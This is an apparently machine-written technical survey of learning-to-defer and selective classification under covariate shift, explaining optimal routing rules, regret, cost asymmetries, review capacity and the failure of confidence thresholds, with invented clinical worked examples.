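# Routing decisions between humans and models under covariate shift

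## How cases are divided between a model and a person

Many organisations use a routing rule to assign each case either to a machine-learning model, which decides it alone, or to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation at Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

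Developers fit a routing rule on cases they have collected. Later cases may differ, for example because the patients are older, the images come from another camera, or users write a new kind of post. The rule may then leave the model with cases a person should have handled, or send people many cases the model could have handled. Which error occurs depends largely on what has changed.

### The parts of the system

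One example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina of people with diabetes and can cause blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) built a test suite from retina photographs that medical experts had graded from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). The model predicts whether the grade is 2 or higher, the level at which international guidelines call for an ophthalmologist, and gives each photograph an uncertainty score. If the score is below a set threshold, the model's diagnosis is used without further review. Otherwise, a medical expert examines the photograph.

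A system that divides cases between a model and a doctor has a classifier, which diagnoses from a photograph, and a rejector, which uses the same photograph (often together with the classifier's output) to decide whether to keep the case or defer it. The doctor is the human expert, who reads the deferred photographs and makes the final diagnosis. Asking the doctor takes time and money even when the answer is right, so the system also includes a cost of asking.

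Mozannar and Sontag combine these parts in one loss. In a simple version, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0, and consulting the expert adds a charge c(x):

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) ]

Here x is the photograph, y the correct diagnosis, h the classifier, m the doctor's diagnosis and r the rejector, which defers to the doctor when r(x) = 1. E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. If the penalty for deferring is 0.05 and the doctor misdiagnoses one in ten photographs of a certain kind, the average loss from deferring such a photograph is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

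The correct diagnosis y is separate from the doctor's diagnosis m, even though both may come from doctors. In the chest X-ray example in *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), y could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while m is the reading of a single radiologist outside that panel. Training a full deferral system therefore requires people to supply both y and m for each case, which makes the data expensive. The doctor may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history.

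### From rejecting cases to deferring them

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is the classic treatment of classifiers that may decline to answer. A pattern recognition system can make fewer errors if it rejects more patterns, and Chow described the rule that best trades off errors against rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates this rule by assigning a loss to each misclassification and a fixed loss to each rejection. The classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss of rejecting. If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.1, the clinic's classifier should diagnose a photograph only when the likelier diagnosis has at least a 90% chance of being right.

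Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were known exactly. A clinic has only estimates, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors.

Penalties for errors and for deferring to a person are also hard to set when a missed disease and an hour of a doctor's time have no common unit. Later researchers often set a target instead. They either cap the error rate and keep as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to keep and minimise the error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and studied the trade-off between the share of cases a classifier keeps and its error rate on them. Franc and colleagues proved that both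 targets, like Chow's penalties, lead to a strategy of ranking cases by expected error and keeping those below a cutoff, with only the cutoff differing.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to trained networks. Their algorithm uses a labelled sample to search for a confidence threshold that, with high probability, holds the error on the cases the network keeps below a chosen ceiling. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that classified about 93.5% of all validation images correctly. With the ceiling set at 1%, the network kept 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. The guarantee requires that the labelled sample and the future cases come from the same distribution.

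In all of this work, a rejected case leaves the system. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) objected that somebody still has to decide it, and that this person is better at some cases than at others. The paper introduced learning to defer, in which the rejector takes the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses into account. Its example is a melanoma detector that performs badly on melanomas without pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the detector should answer despite its low confidence. The paper also proved that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, because the two objectives coincide when the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case.

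Mozannar and Sontag then gave a practical way to train such systems with any number of classes. The loss L jumps between 0 and 1, so ordinary methods can't optimise it directly. They replaced it with a smooth loss and proved that minimising this loss over all possible functions yields the same classifier and rejector as minimising the original. In practice, the network needs only one extra output, for "defer".

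The theory has since developed mostly for stable conditions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for instance, compares routing policies under a fixed deployment distribution and does not model changes in the experts' behaviour.

### A deferred case gets a fallible answer

Abstention only withholds the model's answer, whereas deferral replaces it with a person's, which may be wrong. A clinic that defers its hardest photographs can therefore report a low error rate for the classifier and still give many patients a wrong diagnosis.

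The person's reliability may also vary from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Most earlier work on deferral assumes that the expert's reliability does not change.

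*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes learning to defer as having either the model or the human decide each case, and contrasts it with systems where the human always decides and the policy chooses what information to show. Mozannar and colleagues prefer deferral to showing people the model's answer, because people tend to over-rely on that answer when it is wrong. With deferral, however, nobody checks the cases the model decides.

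### Three ways to build a rejector

The simplest rejector is a threshold on the classifier's confidence. A rejector can also be trained, either as a separate model once the classifier is finished or together with the classifier. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares all three approaches on more than 100,000 eye photographs, using them to detect glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye.

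Their simplest threshold method takes the network's score for "glaucoma", s, which ranges from 0 to 1, and computes the uncertainty as 1 − 2·|s − 0.5|. A score of 0.5 gives the maximum uncertainty of 1, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.2. The system defers every photograph whose uncertainty is above a chosen level. For the rejector trained afterwards, they trained a group of networks and then a small network that used the group's outputs and two measures of the group's uncertainty to produce either a diagnosis or a deferral. In the joint version, a single network learned "glaucoma", "no glaucoma" and "defer" as three possible outputs.

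A clinic with fewer doctors on duty can defer fewer cases by changing one number, the threshold. To get different deferral rates from the learned rejectors, Wundram and Baumgartner had to train ten models per method, each with a different penalty for deferring.

Joint training has an advantage when the classifier is too simple to do well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary. If developers train the classifier first, they fit it to both groups, and it probably separates neither properly. Joint training can assign the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier to the smaller one alone. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a classifier trained first cannot benefit from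 information about which cases the rejector will later remove. They add that joint training needs an algorithm designed for the particular classifier and rejector, and usually more computation.

A rejector can be learned without any information about the doctor. Both learned methods in the glaucoma study applied a fixed penalty for deferral and used no doctors' answers, so they are closer to Chow's approach than to that of Madras and colleagues. The study scored each method by its accuracy on the photographs it did not defer. This measures how well a rejector finds the classifier's mistakes, but not whether a doctor would have corrected them.

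### Ten photographs

An invented example shows how to compute the usual quantities. A classifier and a doctor both read ten photographs, and the rejector defers to the doctor whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.80.

| Photograph | Confidence | Classifier | Doctor | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | right | classifier |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | right | classifier |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | wrong | classifier |
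| 4 | 0.92 | right | right | classifier |
| 5 | 0.90 | wrong | right | classifier |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | right | classifier |
| 7 | 0.75 | right | wrong | doctor |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | right | doctor |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | right | doctor |
| 10 | 0.55 | right | right | doctor |

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier keeps, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The deferral rate is the share it passes to the doctor, 40%. Selective risk is the error rate on the kept cases. The classifier is wrong on one of its six photographs, so its selective risk is about 17%. The error rate of the whole system also includes the doctor's mistakes. It is 20%, because photographs 5 and 7 end with a wrong diagnosis. Alone, the classifier would have erred on 30% of the photographs and the doctor on 20%, so routing matches the doctor's error rate while the doctor reads four photographs instead of ten.

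Selective risk can be a misleading guide for setting the threshold. At a threshold of 0.91 the classifier keeps photographs 1 to 4, its selective risk is zero, and the system's error falls to 10%. At 0.96 the selective risk is still zero, but photograph 3 now goes to the doctor, who gets it wrong, and the system's error is back at 20%.

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. On the six kept photographs, the average confidence is 0.93 and the classifier is right 83% of the time. On the four deferred ones, the figures are 0.65 and 50%. The classifier is overconfident in both groups, although a real check would need far more than ten cases. A classifier can rank cases well without being calibrated, and Geifman and El-Yaniv note that a threshold needs only a sensible ranking. Rescaling every confidence in the table and moving the threshold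 to match would leave the same photographs deferred. The absolute values matter when the system compares the classifier's chance of being right with the doctor's, as the best routing rule does.

### What can change between source and target

The source is the distribution of cases on which developers fitted the system, and the target is the distribution of cases on which it is used. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes between source and target, while the relation between input and correct answer, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a clinic might begin to see more patients with faint lesions, while the chance of disease for a photograph with a given appearance stays the same.

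A change in the mix of cases can by itself change most of the numbers above. If the clinic receives a second photograph just like number 5, coverage rises from 6 in 10 to 7 in 11 and selective risk rises from 1 in 6 to 2 in 7, with the same classifier, threshold and doctor.

Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, p(y), while photographs of diseased eyes and of healthy eyes each look the same as before. Suppose that 20% of patients have the disease and that a certain spot is four times as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones. A photograph with the spot then has a 50% chance of showing disease. If the share of patients with the disease doubles to 40%, that chance rises to 73%. Label shift therefore changes p(y | x), which by definition stays the same under covariate shift.

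The correct answers may also change, which researchers often call concept shift. If a new guideline counts mild retinopathy as grounds for referral, the correct answer for some photographs changes even though the patients and cameras are the same.

New classes are a further problem. A classifier that can answer only "healthy" or "retinopathy" has no right answer for an eye with glaucoma, so it should hand the case to a person however confident it is. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, call such inputs "label-shifted", which is not the usual meaning of the term. They call inputs "covariate-shifted" when the input distribution has changed but the classes are known. This definition is looser than the one above because it does not require p(y | x) to stay fixed.

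Experiments rarely isolate one kind of shift. The "Country Shift" test of Band and colleagues trains models on photographs from the United States and tests them on photographs from India, so the patients, equipment and amount of image noise all change together. Both collections use the same grading scale, but if graders applied it differently, the correct answers changed too. The "Severity Shift" test trains models on grades 0 to 2 and tests them on 3,524 photographs of grades 3 and 4. All of these show disease that needs referral, compared with roughly a fifth of the original collection, so the frequency of the labels changes along with the appearance of the eyes. Both tests are useful for finding out whether a system fails, but less useful for identifying which change caused the failure.

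Artificially corrupting photographs can change the relation between input and correct answer, which covariate shift in the strict sense leaves unchanged. Wundram and Baumgartner added five levels of noise and five levels of blur to their test photographs, because their data already contained most naturally occurring flaws. The labels still described the original eye. Suppose, to simplify, that a photograph either shows lesions or does not, and that in the source 98% of photographs without visible lesions come from healthy eyes. If every photograph is then blurred until no lesions are visible, and 20% of the patients have the disease, only 80% of photographs without visible lesions come from healthy eyes. No classifier can recover what the blur removed, and neither can a doctor who reads the same file, unless the clinic can take the photograph again.

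A real change of equipment can make models too inaccurate for a test of deferral to be useful. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera absent from their training data, but decided that measuring deferral on these photographs would be meaningless because none of their models classified them acceptably.

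## The best routing rule and what covariate shift changes in it

If developers knew exactly how often the model and the human are right on each kind of input, they could find the best routing rule with one comparison per case. Take a finished classifier h and the loss L given earlier, with the same charge c for every deferral. Let acc_M(x) be the model's chance of being right on input x, or P(h(x) = y | x), and let acc_H(x) be the human's, or P(m = y | x). The expected loss is 1 − acc_M(x) if the model keeps the case and 1 − acc_H(x) + c if the human gets it. The system's loss is the average of these amounts over all inputs, and the choice on one input has no effect on the loss from another. The lowest average therefore comes from taking the cheaper option on each input separately:

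defer x when acc_H(x) − acc_M(x) > c

Mozannar and Sontag proved this for c = 0. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to positive c. The paper studies cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one, but the algebra is the same when a human replaces the larger model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for any loss function, which defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c.

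The human term describes the one person who will receive the case, not a panel. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that under squared error, replacing individual human answers with their average misstates the loss from deferring. For example, if an eye's true grade is 2 and two doctors grade it 1 and 3, their average is correct, but each doctor is off by one grade.

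When the human is equally accurate on every input, the rule reduces to Chow's threshold on the model's probability of being correct. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives this threshold in terms of costs. Review saves money only when q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the probability that a field read from a document is correct, r_H is the share of fields still wrong after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If the reviewer leaves 10% of fields wrong and a review costs 5% as much as an error, the threshold is 0.85. If the threshold is zero or less, no field is worth reviewing.

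Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a threshold also gives the best trade-off when the human's accuracy varies, provided that ranking inputs by the model's accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the model's advantage over the human. This condition can fail when the human is a specialist. In one of their experiments, a second model took the human's role. It had trained on every dog picture in a large image collection but on only a few per cent of the other pictures. A threshold on the first model's confidence sent the second model pictures of other things, which it classified poorly. A rule that compared the two models' confidence did better.

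The rule is best only among systems that choose between the model's answer and the human's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case with four possible labels in which the model's feature narrows the choice to two, so the model is right half the time. The expert can supply a second feature that determines which of the two is correct. A model given both features is always right, and no system that only chooses between the model's answer and the expert's can match it.

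### The same rule on a different mix of inputs

The comparison uses two probabilities conditional on x, and neither depends on how often x occurs. Soen and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They compare two reweighted versions of the data, one giving more weight to inputs on which the model does well and the other to inputs on which the expert does well, and the input frequencies cancel in the ratio of the two. So under pure covariate shift, a rejector with exact accuracies makes the same decision on every input as it did before the shift.

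In a routing system, "pure" covariate shift must leave more unchanged than the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes that correct answers, system outputs and losses all keep the same relation to the input. When the system includes a human, the human's accuracy on a given input, acc_H(x), must also stay fixed, which the usual definition of covariate shift does not guarantee. For example, a doctor who reads a photograph alongside the patient's history may be right 90% of the time. At a clinic where few patients bring records, the same doctor may be right less often on identical photographs, even though the chance of disease given the photograph is the same.

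A small invented example has two kinds of case and a charge of c = 0.05.

| | Routine cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 95% | 60% |
| Human is right | 90% | 90% |
| Loss if the model keeps the case | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Loss if the human gets it | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Best choice | keep | defer |

In the source, 10% of cases are rare, so the rule defers 10% and its loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.06. In the target, half the cases are rare. The rule is unchanged, but it defers 50% of cases and its loss is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10.

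| Policy | Loss in the source | Loss in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Never defer | 0.085 | 0.225 |
| Always defer | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Best rule when humans can take only 10% of cases | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The rejector's decision is still the best possible one for every case. The deferral rate rises fivefold and the loss rises by two thirds because the cases have become harder, though a clinic that saw these increases might mistakenly conclude that the rejector had broken.

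The last row of the table shows the practical difficulty. A clinic with 1,000 photographs a day needed doctors for 100 of them before the shift and now needs doctors for 500. If it still has capacity for only 100, the model must decide 400 rare cases, each at a loss of 0.40 instead of 0.15. This raises the average loss by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 to 0.20, twice what the rule would achieve with enough doctors.

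### What a mistaken rejector costs

If the rejector overestimates the model's accuracy on rare cases as 90%, the human appears to have no advantage, and the rejector never defers. In the source, the loss is 0.085 instead of 0.06, an excess of 0.025. In the target, it is 0.225 instead of 0.10, an excess of 0.125. The excess grows fivefold, as does the share of rare cases. Developers who trusted the rejector's estimates would expect a loss of 0.075 in the target, a third of the true figure.

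Jitkrittum and colleagues give the general formula for this excess, also known as regret. Let α(x) = acc_M(x) − acc_H(x) + c, which is the extra loss from deferring x rather than keeping it. The best rule r* defers when α(x) is negative. Any rejector r has an expected loss equal to the model's error rate plus the average of α(x) over the cases that r defers. Subtracting the same expression for r* leaves

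regret(r) = E[ (1{r(x) = 1} − 1{α(x) < 0}) · α(x) ]

The bracket is 0 wherever r agrees with the best rule. It is +1 on a case that r defers and should have kept, and −1 on a case that r keeps and should have deferred. Either way the product is the absolute value of α(x), so the formula simplifies to

regret(r) = E[ |α(x)| · 1{r(x) ≠ r*(x)} ]

On a rare case, α is 0.60 − 0.90 + 0.05 = −0.25. The mistaken rejector therefore loses 0.25 on each rare case, and since 10% of cases are rare, its regret is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025.

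To carry the formula over to the target, weight each source case by the density ratio w(x), the frequency of x in the target divided by its frequency in the source. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) derives the identity behind this step: under covariate shift, the expected loss in the target equals the expected value of w(x) times the loss in the source. Applied to regret, it gives

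regret in the target = E_source[ w(x) · |α(x)| · 1{r(x) ≠ r*(x)} ]

In the example, w is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for rare cases and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for routine ones. All of the rejector's mistakes are on rare cases, so its regret grows by a factor of 5. Suppose a second rejector defers every case, including routine ones that it should not defer. It has a regret of 0.10 on each routine case and none on rare ones, so the shift lowers its overall regret. The second rejector therefore has higher regret than the first in the source (0.09 against 0.025) but lower regret in the target (0.05 against 0.125).

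If no input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source, a rejector's regret in the target is at most B times its regret in the source. *Certify or Refuse* assumes such a limit, which rules out target inputs that never occur in the source. A rejector can have zero regret in the source and still be wrong on every such input.

The size of an error in estimating the model's accuracy is a poor guide to the loss it causes. If the human is right on 90% of rare cases and c = 0.05, the rejector should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 85%. A rejector that estimates the model's accuracy at 80%, which is 20 points too high, still defers and loses nothing. If its estimate is 86% or 90%, it doesn't defer and loses 0.25 per rare case.

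### Unequal error costs and a fallible reviewer

So far every error has carried the same penalty. In screening, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) derives the rule for unequal penalties. Its illustrative penalties, from an experiment on predicting river temperatures harmful to salmon, are 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review.

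A wrong "healthy" answer is a miss, with a loss of 100, and a wrong "diseased" answer is a false alarm, with a loss of 3. If the reviewer is always right, deferring has a loss of exactly 1. A "healthy" answer with error probability e has an expected loss of 100e, so it should go to review when e is above 0.01. A "diseased" answer has an expected loss of 3e, so it should go to review when e is above 1/3. An eye should therefore be cleared without review only if the "healthy" answer is at least 99% likely to be correct, but a "diseased" answer needs to be only about 67% likely to be correct, so one confidence threshold cannot work for both.

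The same rule can be written in terms of p, the probability of disease. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives this form for calibrated scores and an error-free manual review. With the costs above, reporting "healthy" costs 100p on average and reporting "diseased" costs 3(1 − p), so the system should report "healthy" when p is below 0.01, report "diseased" when p is above 0.667, and send all other cases to a person.

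A reviewer's miss costs as much as the model's, so Yu and colleagues add the reviewer's expected mistakes to the cost of deferring. If the reviewer is right with probability a, whether or not the eye is diseased, a review costs

1 + (1 − a) · (100p + 3(1 − p))

Setting this expression equal to 100p and then to 3(1 − p) gives the two ends of the range in which review is cheapest.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Range of p in which review is cheapest |
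|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 to 0.667 |
| 95% | 0.012 to 0.236 |
| 90% | 0.014 to 0.134 |
| 80% | 0.020 to 0.063 |

Reviewer errors hardly change the lower end of the range of p where review is worthwhile, but they greatly reduce the upper end. At p = 0.4, reporting disease without review costs 1.8 on average. A perfect reviewer would lower that to 1, but one who is right 95% of the time would raise it to about 3.1, because they would sometimes clear a diseased eye. At these costs, no photograph is worth reviewing if the reviewer's accuracy is below about 67%.

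The table assumes that the system can choose which diagnosis to report. Many classifiers, including the one in the river experiment, answer "yes" only when the probability is above one half. Such a classifier labels a photograph with p = 0.4 "healthy", at an expected cost of 40. Sending the photograph to a 95% accurate reviewer then looks much better, but lowering the classifier's cutoff would reduce the expected cost even more.

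### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Sending a set of cases to a person changes the answers only on that set. If the set makes up a share s of all cases, the system's accuracy changes by s times the difference between the reviewer's accuracy and the model's on those cases. Deferring therefore raises accuracy only if the reviewer's accuracy on those cases exceeds the model's, which Yu and colleagues call the break-even accuracy.

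Comparing overall accuracies can lead to the wrong routing decision. In the source distribution of the routine-and-rare example, the model is right on 91.5% of all cases and the human on 90%, but giving the human the rare cases raises the system's accuracy to 94.5%.

In the river experiment, the model was right on 92.7% of all days and on 93.05% of the days that the policy deferred, so Yu and colleagues predicted that reviewers would need 93.05% accuracy to break even. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the system's accuracy to 91.3%, and those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%, which puts the break-even point where they predicted. The model could do slightly better on the deferred days than on the rest because the policy chose days by expected loss rather than by the probability of an error. A prediction of "safe" with a 5% chance of being wrong has a high expected loss when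 the loss from a miss is 100.

For the same reason, a reviewer below the break-even can still save money. Suppose the model calls a photograph healthy with p = 0.05. It is right 95% of the time, and its expected cost is 5. A reviewer who is right only 90% of the time has an expected cost of 1.79, including the review, because most of the extra mistakes are cheap false alarms. A clinic that judged reviewers by accuracy alone would stop these reviews, and its costs would rise.

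Covariate shift can move the break-even by changing the mix of deferred cases. Suppose a clinic sends every photograph to a doctor who is right on 90% of them. In the source, the model would be right on 91.5%, so deferring makes the clinic slightly less accurate. In the target, the model would be right on only 77.5%, so deferring to the same doctor makes the clinic much more accurate. A break-even that developers measured on source data can therefore be far too strict for the target, or too lenient if the shift goes the other way.

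### What can make the rule itself change

Rejectors rely on estimated accuracies, which can be less reliable on target data even when the true accuracy for each input stays the same. Developers usually judge these estimates by their average error on source data, where errors on rare inputs count for little. The rejector that estimates the model's accuracy at 90% on rare cases is off by 30 points there. If it is exact elsewhere, its mean squared error is 0.009 in the source and 0.045 in the target. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that, given enough data, a model flexible enough to express the true relation still predicts optimally under covariate shift, while one that is too rigid may fit only some regions of the input space well.

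A rejector may also be unable to distinguish routine cases from rare ones, in which case it has to treat them all alike. In the source, its best policy is never to defer, with a loss of 0.085 against 0.15 for always deferring. In the target, its best policy is always to defer, with a loss of 0.15 against 0.225 for never deferring. The best policy reverses even though the model's and the human's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Cross-validation on source cases, the usual way to choose between candidate models, would have picked the wrong policy for the target. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), which credits the formulation of covariate shift to Shimodaira (2000), notes that cross-validation is biased under covariate shift unless it weights the source cases to match the target.

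A binding review budget also ties the rule to the mix of inputs. Okati and colleagues proved that, when people can take at most a share b of cases, the best policy computes the model's expected loss minus the human's, d(x), and defers the cases where d(x) exceeds a threshold t:

t = the value of τ ≥ 0 that minimises E[ τ · b + max(d(x) − τ, 0) ]

The average in this formula is taken over the input distribution, so the threshold t changes when the distribution does. If a shift brings more cases on which the human has a large advantage, t rises, and the model handles some cases that would have gone to people under the old threshold.

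In the routine-and-rare example, d is 0.30 for rare cases and −0.05 for routine ones. With a cap of 10%, any threshold from 0 up to just below 0.30 works in the source, since it defers only the rare cases. In the target, the formula gives t = 0.30, which equals d for every rare case, so a strict threshold would defer none of them. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, break such ties at random, which here means deferring each rare case with probability 0.2. They also proved that finding the best rule without random choices is NP-hard when there are finitely many inputs, because fitting blocks of cases under the cap is a form of the knapsack problem.

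Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that a cap on deferrals has the same effect as a higher charge for deferring. The 10% cap in the target is equivalent to raising c from 0.05 to 0.30, the level at which deferring a rare case no longer lowers the loss. Yu and colleagues add that if people first take the cases where their review saves the most, each extra unit of review capacity saves no more than the one before it. In the target, every extra percentage point of capacity lowers the loss by 0.0025 until people can take half the cases. Beyond that, extra capacity does not lower the loss, because only routine cases remain.

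Charusaie and Samadi's result also covers other limits on averages. For example, if the system must keep the rate of positive decisions similar across two demographic groups, the best rule adjusts its comparison by an amount that depends on each group's share of the population, so a change in those shares can change the rule.

Queues make the charge depend on the backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model experts who are always right but can review only a limited number of cases per round, and each case incurs a cost for every round it waits. They proved that the best policy replaces the fixed charge with a marginal cost, which includes the delay that one more case adds to the queue. If a waiting case costs 0.01 per round and the experts finish a case in half of the rounds, clearing a queue of one costs 0.02, while a tenth case adds 0.20 to the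 cost of clearing the queue. The same case may therefore deserve review when the queue is short but not when it is long. A shift that brings more hard cases lengthens the queue and so raises the charge for all of them. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a similar loop for people who check AI drafts, in which review time adds to congestion and congestion makes reviewers check more selectively.

The human's accuracy can change while the model's task stays the same. Mou and colleagues add a time index to the best rule so that the system compares the model with the human's current accuracy. In the example, rare cases should go to the human as long as the human is right on more than 65% of them. If a fivefold workload lowered the human's accuracy on them from 90% to 80%, they should still go to the human, but the loss in the target would rise from 0.10 to 0.15. If accuracy fell to 60%, they should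 go to the model instead. To track such changes, Mou and colleagues give the rejector the human's recent record of right and wrong answers. The record covers only deferred cases, so a system that stops deferring gets no new evidence of whether the human's accuracy has recovered.

The costs can change as well. If a clinic lowers its estimate of the harm of a miss from 100 to 10, it should send "healthy" answers to a perfect reviewer when their error probability is above 0.1, instead of 0.01.

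## Why confidence thresholds can defer too little on shifted inputs

The best rule compares the model's true accuracy on an input with the human's. Neither figure is available in most systems, so many of them defer every case where the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold. Developers chose that threshold on source data, where nearly every answer above it was right. After a shift, the model makes more mistakes because more of its inputs are hard or unfamiliar. Its confidence often falls too, but by less than its accuracy. The deferral rate may rise, but by too little, because many of the new mistakes have confidence above the threshold and are never sent to a person.

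Pure covariate shift is enough to cause this. Many different inputs can share a confidence of 0.9, and the model may be right on 99% of some kinds and 60% of others. If the harder kinds become more common, the share of right answers at that confidence falls, even though the model's accuracy on each input stays the same. The density ratio w(x) gives the new share for all inputs with confidence s:

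P_target(right | s) = E_source[ w(x) · acc_M(x) | s(x) = s ] / E_source[ w(x) | s(x) = s ]

Suppose the model in the routine-and-rare example can't distinguish routine cases from rare ones and gives every case a confidence of 0.915. It is perfectly calibrated in the source, but in the target it is right only 77.5% of the time. The system still never defers, because 0.915 is above the threshold of 0.85 (the human's accuracy minus the charge), even though deferring every case would now be the better policy.

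### Lost calibration and lost ranking

Errors can end up above a threshold because the confidence scores are too high but still rank cases sensibly by how likely the model is to be correct, or because the scores no longer rank them this way at all. In a hypothetical system, developers want at most 5% errors among the cases the model keeps, and a threshold of 0.85 achieves this on 1,000 source cases. The table shows two possible patterns of model accuracy on 1,000 target cases.

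| Confidence | Source cases | Right in source | Target cases | Right in target if only calibration is lost | Right in target if ranking is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 99% | 300 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 90% | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 70% | 250 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50% | 150 | 28% | 60% |

Both versions of the target have the same confidence scores and the same overall accuracy.

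| | Source | Target, only calibration lost | Target, ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy on all cases | 86% | 60% | 60% |
| Deferral rate at threshold 0.85 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.85 | 4.9% | 22% | 40% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.95 | 1% | 4% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

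The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases at each confidence level. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

If only calibration is lost, raising the threshold to 0.95 brings selective risk back under 5%, but people must then take 70% of the cases. If ranking is lost, the model gets 40% of the cases it keeps wrong at every threshold, and the only remedy is to defer everything. The calibration error is almost the same either way, so you can't tell from it which fault has occurred. In the last column, replacing every confidence with 0.60 would reduce the calibration error to zero without improving routing.

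*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of confidence leaves accuracy on the selected cases unchanged, so rescaling cannot restore a lost ranking. Moving the threshold is a simpler repair, but it requires labelled cases from the target. Without them, the developers cannot know that answers with a confidence of 0.90 are now right only 60% of the time.

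### When confidence alone is enough

Even a perfect ranking of the model's answers ignores the person who will receive the case. The condition under which this does no harm, mentioned earlier, is Lemma 4.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues. For every pair of inputs x and x′, it requires that

acc_M(x) ≤ acc_M(x′) exactly when acc_M(x) − acc_H(x) ≤ acc_M(x′) − acc_H(x′)

A human who is equally accurate on every input satisfies the condition. A human who finds the same inputs hard as the model does also satisfies it, provided the human's accuracy falls less than the model's from easier to harder inputs.

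A shift can undermine the threshold in two ways. First, the lemma is about true accuracy, but a real system has only the model's stated confidence, which may not match its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Second, the target may contain more inputs that violate the condition. For example, suppose the model is right on 95% of sharp photographs and the doctor on 90%, while on badly blurred ones the model is right on 55% and the doctor on 45%. A confidence threshold sends the blurred photographs to the doctor first, although the model's advantage is greater there. This causes few extra errors in a clinic where blur is rare, but many more in one where an old camera often produces blurred photographs.

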